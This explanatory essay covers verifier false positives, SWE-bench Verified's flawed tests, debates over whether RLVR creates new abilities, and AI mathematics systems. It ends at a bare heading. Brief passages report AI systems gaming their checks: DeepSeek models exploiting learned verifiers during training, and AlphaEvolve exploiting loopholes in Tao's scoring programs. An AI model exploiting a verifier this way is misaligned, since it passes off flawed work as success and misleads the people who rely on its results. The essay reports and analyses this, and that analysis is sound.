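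### Tests that reject correct work

A verifier can also reject correct answers. If it accepts only a fraction τ of them, the ceiling becomes

τp / (τp + (1 − p)f)

Halving τ lowers the ceiling as much as doubling f. With p at 0.1 and f at 0.05, a verifier that rejects half of the correct answers lowers the ceiling from 69% to 53%. Rejecting correct answers matters even more when there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's data on a programming agent, filtering out patches that a verifier scored below 50% lowered the success rate of single attempts from 32.5% to 25.1%.

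Stroebl and colleagues considered wrongly rejected answers the lesser problem, because a system can keep trying until the verifier accepts a correct one. They noted that retrying fails if the verifier rejects every correct solution, but were unsure whether this happens in practice. An audit described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) suggests that something close to this does happen.

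SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems which, like those in SWE-bench Lite, come from real software projects. The model sees a description of each problem but not the tests that determine whether its change to the code is right. OpenAI created the set in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems to remove those with unfair tests. In February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 problems in the set that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

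In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, requiring details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so many working solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other faults that the original programmer had fixed at the same time. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

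About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, are flawed. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests could explain most of the remaining failures. Models solved some of the flawed problems using material they had seen in training, so these problems do not set an exact limit on scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on later release notes for a detail that the problem description did not require. Such tests favour models that remember the original solution over models that solve the problem in their own way.

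OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed". Problems with the tests explained a good part of the slowdown that had prompted the audit, when scores rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, though it had looked like a limit on the models. Experts spent many hours finding this out, and more computing power could not easily have replaced their work at the time.

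### Does a better generator or a better verifier raise the ceiling?

Written as odds, the ceiling treats the two alike. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are

p/(1 − p) × τ/f

so doubling the generator's odds of success helps exactly as much as halving the false positives. In practice, the mistakes of a better generator are harder to catch, which cancels some of the gain unless the verifier improves too.

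A strong verifier can sometimes make up for a weak generator. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that Gemma2-9B nearly matched the larger Gemma2-27B when GPT-4o checked its answers. This is consistent with the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues found, because they kept the verifier fixed and compared models that were much further apart. However, the system with the small model still depends on a strong model to do the checking.

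Whether a developer can improve a verifier by running it repeatedly depends on whether its errors are independent. Suppose an answer has to pass several checks, each of which accepts 5% of wrong answers. With p at 0.01, one check gives a ceiling of 17%, two independent checks give 80% and three give 99%. But if a fifth of the wrong answers that pass one check, or 1% of all wrong answers, would pass any number of checks, the ceiling cannot rise above about 50%.

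*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) had models check mathematical proofs for errors and vote on whether each reported error was real. When the number of votes rose from 10 to 30, one model went from rejecting 38.7% of flawed proofs to 56.5%, and another from 13.6% to 52.3%. Neither rejected any of the correct proofs in the test. Extra compute alone therefore improved verification, but further votes eventually stop helping, and the better model still accepted 43.5% of flawed proofs. If a generator produced one correct proof in every hundred attempts, only about 2% of the proofs that model accepted would be correct, however many attempts the generator made.

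Extra checks helped much less in *Verification Trap* (2026), where models wrote tests to choose among 64 candidate programs when the problem description contained a false statement. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 made no difference on one set of problems. On another, the share of cases in which the tests picked a wrong program over an available correct one fell by less than three percentage points. The tests relied on the same false statement as the programs, so adding more mostly repeated the mistake.

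Iyengar used the same eight models as judges on two benchmarks and found that taking more verdicts per answer helped on only one. On MATH problems, at least six of the eight judges approved a third of the wrong answers. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, so the extra judging didn't help. On GPQA's science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by up to 4.8 points. A majority vote reinforces the judges' most common verdict, so it helps only where most of them reject the wrong answers.

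Adding a second generator runs into the same difficulty, because models tend to fail on the same problems. If Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B had failed independently on the MATH problems, mixing their attempts would have raised accuracy by 5 points, but the actual gain was 1.6. SWE-bench Verified contains 26 problems that none of 175 programming systems solved. OpenAI's audit suggests that some of those 26 may have gone unsolved because of flaws in the tests rather than in the systems.

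## Does training on checkable answers create new abilities?

A developer with a reliable verifier can use it to improve the generator as well as to filter its answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does this, and researchers agree that it makes models much better at mathematics and programming. They disagree about whether it teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable at finding solutions that the base model would have found given many attempts. If RLVR only improves reliability, the base model sets the limit on what a system can do, but if it creates new abilities, search and checking can take a model beyond what it learned from human text.

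### How a model learns from its own attempts

The best-known public example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek took a base model and trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at the same question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program scores each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs tests.
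3. Each attempt gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group.
4. Training makes the attempts with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

The advantage of an attempt with reward r is

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.9 and the others get −0.26, so a correct answer changes the model more when correct answers are rare.

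GRPO also limits how far the model can move. Let ρ be the new probability of an attempt divided by its old probability. Training maximises the smaller of

ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

where "clip" holds ρ within a set distance of 1. Once a good attempt has become sufficiently more probable, the model gains nothing by favouring it further in that update. A separate penalty keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself.

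Training doesn't identify which steps of an attempt were useful, so if a successful attempt contains a pointless detour, training reinforces that too. Over many attempts, though, pointless steps should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so their effects should roughly cancel.

DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The share of AIME problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and the right format. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training took about 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one chip), or 3.75% of the compute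 used in pretraining.

DeepSeek chose not to use trained models as verifiers for these problems, because it had seen models learn to exploit such verifiers' errors during large-scale training.

### When every attempt fails

If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The table shows how often a group contains both successes and failures for different chances of success per attempt.

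| Chance of success per attempt | Useful groups, 16 attempts | Useful groups, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 81% | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 15% | 92% |

With a success rate of 0.001 and groups of 16 attempts, the model learns nothing from about 98% of groups. More compute helps because larger groups are more likely to include a success. But the model still needs about a thousand attempts for each success, and on a problem with a success rate of one in a billion, no practical group size would be large enough.

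AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because it played against itself, so every game had a winner and a loser to learn from. A model solving mathematics problems has no opponent, so all of its attempts can fail, leaving it no success to learn from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that starting reinforcement learning from a random network is not yet practical for language models, because there are too many possible outputs and almost none of them earn a reward. Pretraining first has to raise the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to be practical.

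Training may still teach a model to solve problems that the base model almost never solves. Practice on easier problems may raise the success rate on harder ones until those also begin to produce useful groups. The main dispute is over how far this can go.

### The evidence that base models already had the ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after RLVR. They tested Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and one Llama model on six sets of mathematics problems. They ran similar comparisons on programming problems and problems with pictures, mostly starting from models that already had some fine-tuning.

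With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models, in one case by nearly 30 percentage points. But as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than the trained version when both had 128 attempts at each. During one training run, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

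Training can raise a model's average score with one attempt while lowering its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. For example, suppose a base model solves one problem on 20% of attempts and another on 2%. Training raises the first rate to 80% and cuts the second to 0.05%. The average score with one attempt rises from 11% to 40%, but expected coverage with 256 attempts falls from almost 100% to 56%.

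Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could solve nearly all the problems the trained models solved. On two AIME problems, they measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers and found that these answers were similar to ones the base model was itself likely to write. They concluded that RLVR had not created new reasoning and that the base model limited what RLVR could achieve. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked answers, did raise coverage at every number of attempts they tried.

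Even on this view, RLVR is very useful. Raising a success rate from 1% to 50% saves a user dozens of attempts, and the user may have no verifier to pick out the right one. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and with each one the model's first-attempt score stayed more than 40 points below the base model's coverage with 256 attempts. Developers could therefore still improve models a lot just by making them more reliable.

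### What coverage with many attempts can show

Lucky guesses can inflate coverage. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Guesses could therefore explain part of a base model's recovery when it gets many attempts, particularly if its attempts are more varied.

Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether the models' correct answers were lucky guesses. On the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved, the base model had sound reasoning in at least one successful attempt for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The programming results are a further check, because a random guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests. Lucky guesses are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern,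 although the AIME samples are tiny.

A model's repeated failure on a problem is also hard to interpret. If 128 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, and 1,024 failures only show that it is probably below 0.3%. Even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write any proof, so no number of attempts separates what a model "contains" from what it does not. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) accordingly treats coverage at large numbers of attempts as a natural but imperfect measure of what a base model can do. It is safer to ask whether training lets a model solve problems that it previously could not solve within a given budget.

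### Longer training and harder problems

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models they tested had not trained for long enough, a possibility they left open. ProRL, a 2025 paper, reported that longer reinforcement learning widened coverage, mainly on tasks where the base model had done badly.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both effects in the same experiments. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared coverage at up to 1,024 attempts. The most common result, as in Yue and colleagues' work, was better first attempts but lower coverage, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen model rarely solved before training, its first-attempt score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its coverage with 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training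 reversed the direction of the change in coverage on a set of programming contests.

Their explanation is that training changes which strategies a model prefers. Suppose a base model uses strategy A on 60% of attempts, B on 30% and C on 10%, and only B and C work on the training problems. In the limiting case of their theory, training eliminates A and keeps the ratio between B and C, so the model uses B 75% of the time and C 25%. On each attempt, it is then two and a half times as likely to solve a similar problem that needs C, but it can no longer solve one that needs A. Coverage can therefore rise or fall without the model learning a new strategy.

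Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods in the models' answers to 240 questions. The trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 methods per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model, but 12.7% of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base attempts compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained attempts used a faster binary search. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model would never have used binary search, which was certainly in its pretraining data.

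Another reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), addresses the groups in which every attempt fails. The researchers first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the edge of its ability. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems near that edge, and ran GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. After three rounds, coverage with 256 attempts had risen by 9.8 percentage points, averaged across five models and three sets of mathematics problems. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

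This shows that a little well-placed help can restart learning where RLVR stalls. It is weaker evidence about what a model can discover by itself, because the teacher supplied solutions the model had not found. Yue and colleagues had already accepted that a model can gain new abilities by learning from a stronger one.

### Building new abilities from simpler ones

A better test of discovery would use no teacher and a task that the base model practically never completes. Long tasks can supply such a test, because success on each step does not guarantee success on the whole. If a task has five independent steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, it completes the task on

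0.3^5 ≈ 0.24%

of attempts. Raising the success rate per step to 70% raises the rate for the whole task to about 17%, a 69-fold improvement.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with four artificial algebraic systems, one of them based on the moves of a Rubik's Cube. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. Of the chains that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained model solved 22.6% on at least one attempt in eight, and the average success rate on these was about 60%. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered.

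Yue and colleagues could reply that the base model already had the ability. A model with a 0.24% success rate has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but it would probably succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. This reply is weaker for longer tasks. With 20 steps instead of five, the base model would succeed about three times in a hundred billion attempts, so saying that it can already do the task has little practical meaning.

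In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) invented the task and controlled all the pretraining data, so they could check every step. Their small model learned rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts.

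The pretrained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved some within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules into single steps, for example turning "bae" directly into "a", although pretraining had shown it only steps that used one rule. It kept finding new combinations and reused old ones on later problems.

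Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate its own successful attempts. The copy improved faster at first but then levelled off. It produced many invalid shortcuts, because an attempt can succeed by luck despite an invalid step, and the copy was trained to imitate every step. GRPO also uses failed attempts, so it discourages steps that are more common in them than in successful ones.

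They repeated the experiment by training Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logical circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved the problems that needed shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, within 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems at four levels of increasing difficulty, each with 40 problems. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required.

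These experiments are the strongest evidence that RLVR can build something new, but they limited the number of tokens. With more tokens, the original model might have solved many of the same problems one step at a time, so part of what training added was shorter solutions. The shortcuts also depended on the pretraining data. When the data contained a similar share of reduction steps but fewer in a row, the model did not reliably develop the shortcuts. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce procedures that the base model practically never uses, but it needs suitable parts to build them from.

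### How much of an answer changes?

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced most of the improvement to a small share of the tokens in a model's answers. They used a small Qwen base model that solved 10% of 120 AIME problems at the first attempt and 19.3% after training with GRPO. In their main experiment, the base model wrote the answers, but they substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. Replacing about 4% of the tokens in this way raised the score to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the improvement from training.

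The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the improvement. Simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices, and neither did a method that favours answers already probable under the base model.

The base model clearly had most of the knowledge needed to write these solutions, which supports Yue and colleagues. But one token can change everything that follows it, so training may have contributed a lot even though few tokens were replaced. A chess player who consulted a grandmaster on two moves out of 50 might win a game they would otherwise have lost. The answers with replaced tokens were also nearly twice as long as the base model's.

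The mixture also had the highest coverage, solving 67.5% of the problems with 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. It kept most of the improvement in first attempts while avoiding some of the loss of variety. Running it is impractical because both models must process every token, but the result suggests that the loss of coverage comes from current training methods and could be avoided while still learning from a verifier.

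### Does more reinforcement learning keep paying off?

Even if RLVR creates new abilities, it may do so too slowly to keep progress going. Ord argued this in October 2025 by dividing the gain from the first reasoning models into two parts. Training made answers of the same length somewhat better, and it also let models make good use of a chain of thought about 30 times longer. The extra length contributed more to the gain, but it uses compute on every query.

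From OpenAI's charts for o1, Ord estimated that a large increase in reinforcement learning was worth only a much smaller increase in tokens per answer. The next model, o3, fitted that estimate. It used roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, but the improvement was worth only about three times as many tokens per answer. Part of the reason is that a model may learn only whether its answer was right from a long attempt at a problem, whereas in pretraining it learns from every token.

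Scaling up reinforcement learning at first added little to total training compute because it started so small. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached about this point in July 2025. He estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would now take a million times more reinforcement learning, which no company could afford.

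The figure of a million is uncertain. Ord obtained it by combining two rough exchange rates, one from pretraining to test-time compute and one from test-time compute to reinforcement learning. The second relies on the charts that Epoch AI warned about. The calculation also assumes that training methods stay the same. Models have improved greatly since October 2025, as the ARC results show, but the leading companies have not published how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. It is therefore stronger evidence against a forecast of slow progress than against Ord's exchange rates.

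A further objection is that developers can train the results of long searches back into a model, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. DeepSeek did the same when it built DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. After a round of reinforcement learning, it sampled many answers, filtered them and fine-tuned the model on the ones it kept. It also used the finished model's reasoning to train smaller ones. Such training saves less compute if the model learns to write answers as long as those it was trained on, but Abdulsalam and colleagues' model learned to use fewer steps when long solutions received no reward.

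### Published scaling curves

Khatri and colleagues provided much better data than OpenAI's unlabelled charts, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They found that the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve as reinforcement-learning compute C increases:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. If B is 1, ten times C_mid gives 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times gives 99%.

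They fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000. The prediction was for new problems of the same kind as those in training, so it does not show that progress on other tasks is equally predictable.

A ceiling seems to support Ord's argument, since it means that returns eventually fall below even the slow growth he described, but this ceiling depended on the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a larger model in the same study matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

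In the middle of the S-shaped curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same amount to the score, so it is hard to tell from a short run whether a ceiling is near. Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale to their first 200 training steps, and the two were almost indistinguishable. When they continued to step 350, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one also trained on programming began to level off. Predictions for programming and planning were less reliable than those for mathematics. Cheng and colleagues also cite an April 2026 report by Meta of straight-line growth in training scores for its model Muse Spark.

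### How should a developer divide compute between pretraining and practice?

Shen and colleagues varied both stages together, which would be too expensive with the largest models. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, trained them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used GRPO on chess puzzles. They rewarded a model only if it got every move in a puzzle right.

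Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games also improved faster. With small budgets, using nearly all the compute for pretraining worked best. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter model. In a similar experiment in mathematics, with a 1-billion-parameter language model, longer pretraining also led to faster improvement afterwards.

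These results support the view that search and computing power complement each other, since models pretrained with more compute gained more from practice with a verifier. They also help explain why researchers disagree about whether this training creates new abilities. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often. For all but the smallest models, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed during reinforcement learning, and spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised it further.

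## Do AI discoveries in mathematics come from better search or stronger models?

Mathematics is the best place to test the claim that search and checking limit progress, because computers can check proofs and almost never accept a wrong one. If search matters more than the model, the systems with the most elaborate searches should make the most discoveries, which was roughly true until 2025. But in 2026, an OpenAI model made progress on hundreds of open problems, mostly working alone from a single prompt.

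### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs that a computer can check. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, the mathematician Taylor (2026) chose it mainly for Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already verified.

On paper, the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even takes one line: 2j + 2k = 2(j + k). In Lean, the writer supplies the number j + k and justifies the algebra with rules Lean already accepts. A small program called the kernel then checks every step and rejects the whole proof if any step fails, so the false positive rate is practically zero.

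This guarantee covers only the formal statement, which a person or a model has to translate from ordinary mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The claim is that for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

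A translation error that makes a statement false does little harm, because Lean will not accept a proof of a false statement. An error that makes the problem easier is worse. Suppose someone accidentally restricts a theorem to numbers that are both even and odd. No such numbers exist, so any claim about them is trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

An expert can find such a mistake in two lines, but some statements are much longer. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and according to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked them all.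 The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition of one group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false.

Developers can at least stop a model from changing the problem it was given. In the benchmark *Lean Eval*, people write the problem statements first, and a program called a comparator checks whether a submission solves them.

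Lean has had a bug that could make it accept an invalid proof. Checking a proof can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, ran out of memory when he tried to check it, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

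### AlphaProof

In 2022 OpenAI described a neural network that wrote Lean proofs for school competition problems, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, in *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022). DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, applied AlphaZero's combination of tree search and training to the same task on a far larger scale:

1. A language model translates about a million problems from ordinary language into tens of millions of Lean statements. Many translations change the problem, but the changed version is usually still good practice.
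2. Lean reports what remains to be proved. A neural network suggests next steps and estimates how much longer the proof will be.
3. A tree search tries the most promising steps first, and Lean runs each one. If a step splits the problem into parts, the search has to prove all of them.
4. When the search finds a complete proof or disproof, the network trains on it and then guides the next round of search.
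5. For a very hard problem, the system can write many variations of it and train on those before returning to the original.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem.

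DeepMind later used past Olympiad problems to measure how much the search contributed. AlphaProof solved about a third of them with two minutes of chip time per problem, and about 44% with 12 hours per problem, or 360 times as much. A further thousandfold increase, which included training on variations of each problem, raised this to about 58%. AlphaProof therefore solved considerably fewer problems with a weaker search, but each gain of 10 to 15 percentage points took hundreds of times more compute.

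In 2025 a general language model did better without any of these tools. Scientific American reports that an experimental OpenAI system scored 35 points at that year's Olympiad, enough for gold, under the contestants' time limit of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. It used no mathematical software, and three former medallists graded its proofs. So a model could solve problems at this level without a verifier checking each step as it worked.

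### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, searches for programs instead of proofs. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. Imagine a grid with three positions in every dimension, and choose as many points as possible without any three lying in a line (lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the other). In eight dimensions the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points, so there are far too many possible sets to try. But a short program can describe a large set if the set is regular enough. FunSearch looks for such a program as follows:

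1. A person writes a program that builds a set one point at a time, but leaves out the function that decides which point to try next. The person also writes an evaluator, which measures the size of the finished set.
2. A language model reads two of the best functions so far and writes a new one.
3. The evaluator runs the new function and scores it. Functions that crash or break the rules drop out.
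4. A database stores the good functions in several separate populations, so that one early success does not take over the whole search. From time to time it replaces the worst populations with functions from the better ones.

FunSearch found a set of 512 points after repeating steps 2 to 4 on the order of a million times. The previous record was 496.

AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, uses Google's stronger Gemini models and can rewrite entire programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. On more than 50 problems, it matched the best known result about three-quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time.

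DeepMind also tried weakening each part of AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication and one other problem. The results got worse when the language model always started from the original program instead of building on the best ones so far, and when the system used only a small language model. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of samples where FunSearch had needed millions, partly because its language model was stronger, though other design improvements must explain some of the difference.

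This approach works only if an evaluator can score imperfect answers. A cap set of 500 points is better than one of 490, but nobody has a comparable score for half a proof. The evaluator also has to be strict. When Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025, they found that it readily exploited loopholes in their scoring programs.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

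By far the largest search that OpenAI has described was for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether a fluid that starts in smooth motion can, under the equations of fluid flow, reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a new internal model found that it can.

OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems on September 1. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others tried to prove that it can break down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved an easier version of the problem, for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours.

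OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the solution to the easier version. It encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and later used its programming agent Codex to share the most useful ideas from each group with the others. After 88 hours, a group of about 10,000 agents had the proof. The work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens.

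The process is much like AlphaEvolve, which also keeps separate populations and builds on their best ideas. But here people and models judged the ideas, because no program could score them. Lean was used only at the end, when GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours formalizing the finished proof.

It is impossible to tell how much the 10,000 agents contributed, because OpenAI switched them to a better-trained version of the model partway through and has not published a comparison with a smaller group. Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens used across all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

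### One agent and one prompt

A month later, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

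| Problem | Agents | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fluids without viscosity (September) | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | About 10,000 | 88 hours |
| Average October result | Usually one | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro |

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that an October result took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes group used about 13 million tokens for each of its 10,000 agents, about as many as a lone agent used for a whole result in October.

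OpenAI says the October results fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%. Most of the rest are general proofs, which an evaluator program like AlphaEvolve's could not have scored.

Earlier signs suggested that simple prompts were becoming enough. First Proof is a set of ten research problems whose answers mathematicians had found but not published. In OpenAI's first attempt, a "chaotic sprint" in February 2026, people prompted the model in ways that broke the rules. OpenAI believed a newer model could meet such challenges with a simple prompting strategy, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*.

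Around the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems. Nobody had made progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade. The tokens used to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, according to a statement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't revealed how much it spent on problems the model failed to solve.

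### Where the search went

OpenAI disclosed the total in October, and it shows that the model made no progress on about nine in ten problems. Giving a model 4,000 problems to see which ones it can solve is a very simple form of search. It also makes accurate checking more important. If the model had offered a proof for every problem and the checkers had accepted 5% of the wrong ones, about a third of the accepted proofs would have been wrong.

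The known error rate is much lower. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, and Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. Either the checking was very good, or the model usually detected its own failures. The second would matter more, because the model would then be doing part of the verification itself. Mathematicians are still reading the papers, though, and may find more errors.

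Lean can't account for all of the checking. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and says it will add more formal proofs as it obtains them. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete formal proof at 42%. They noted a few days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

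The model also searches while it reasons. In three hours it can try many approaches without anyone having to design a search tree or a database. OpenAI has published summaries of the reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how many approaches the model typically tried.

Search and verification may also have contributed during training. OpenAI has not explained how it trained this model, but its reasoning models learn partly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If this one did too, many earlier searches, and checks of their results, helped make a single attempt so productive, as they did for AlphaGo Zero's network.

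The October results are strong evidence that an elaborate search around the model is often unnecessary, even for research problems. They are much weaker evidence against search in general. They also don't show that compute matters less, because training and reasoning both involve searches that use compute.

### Problems that took more than one prompt

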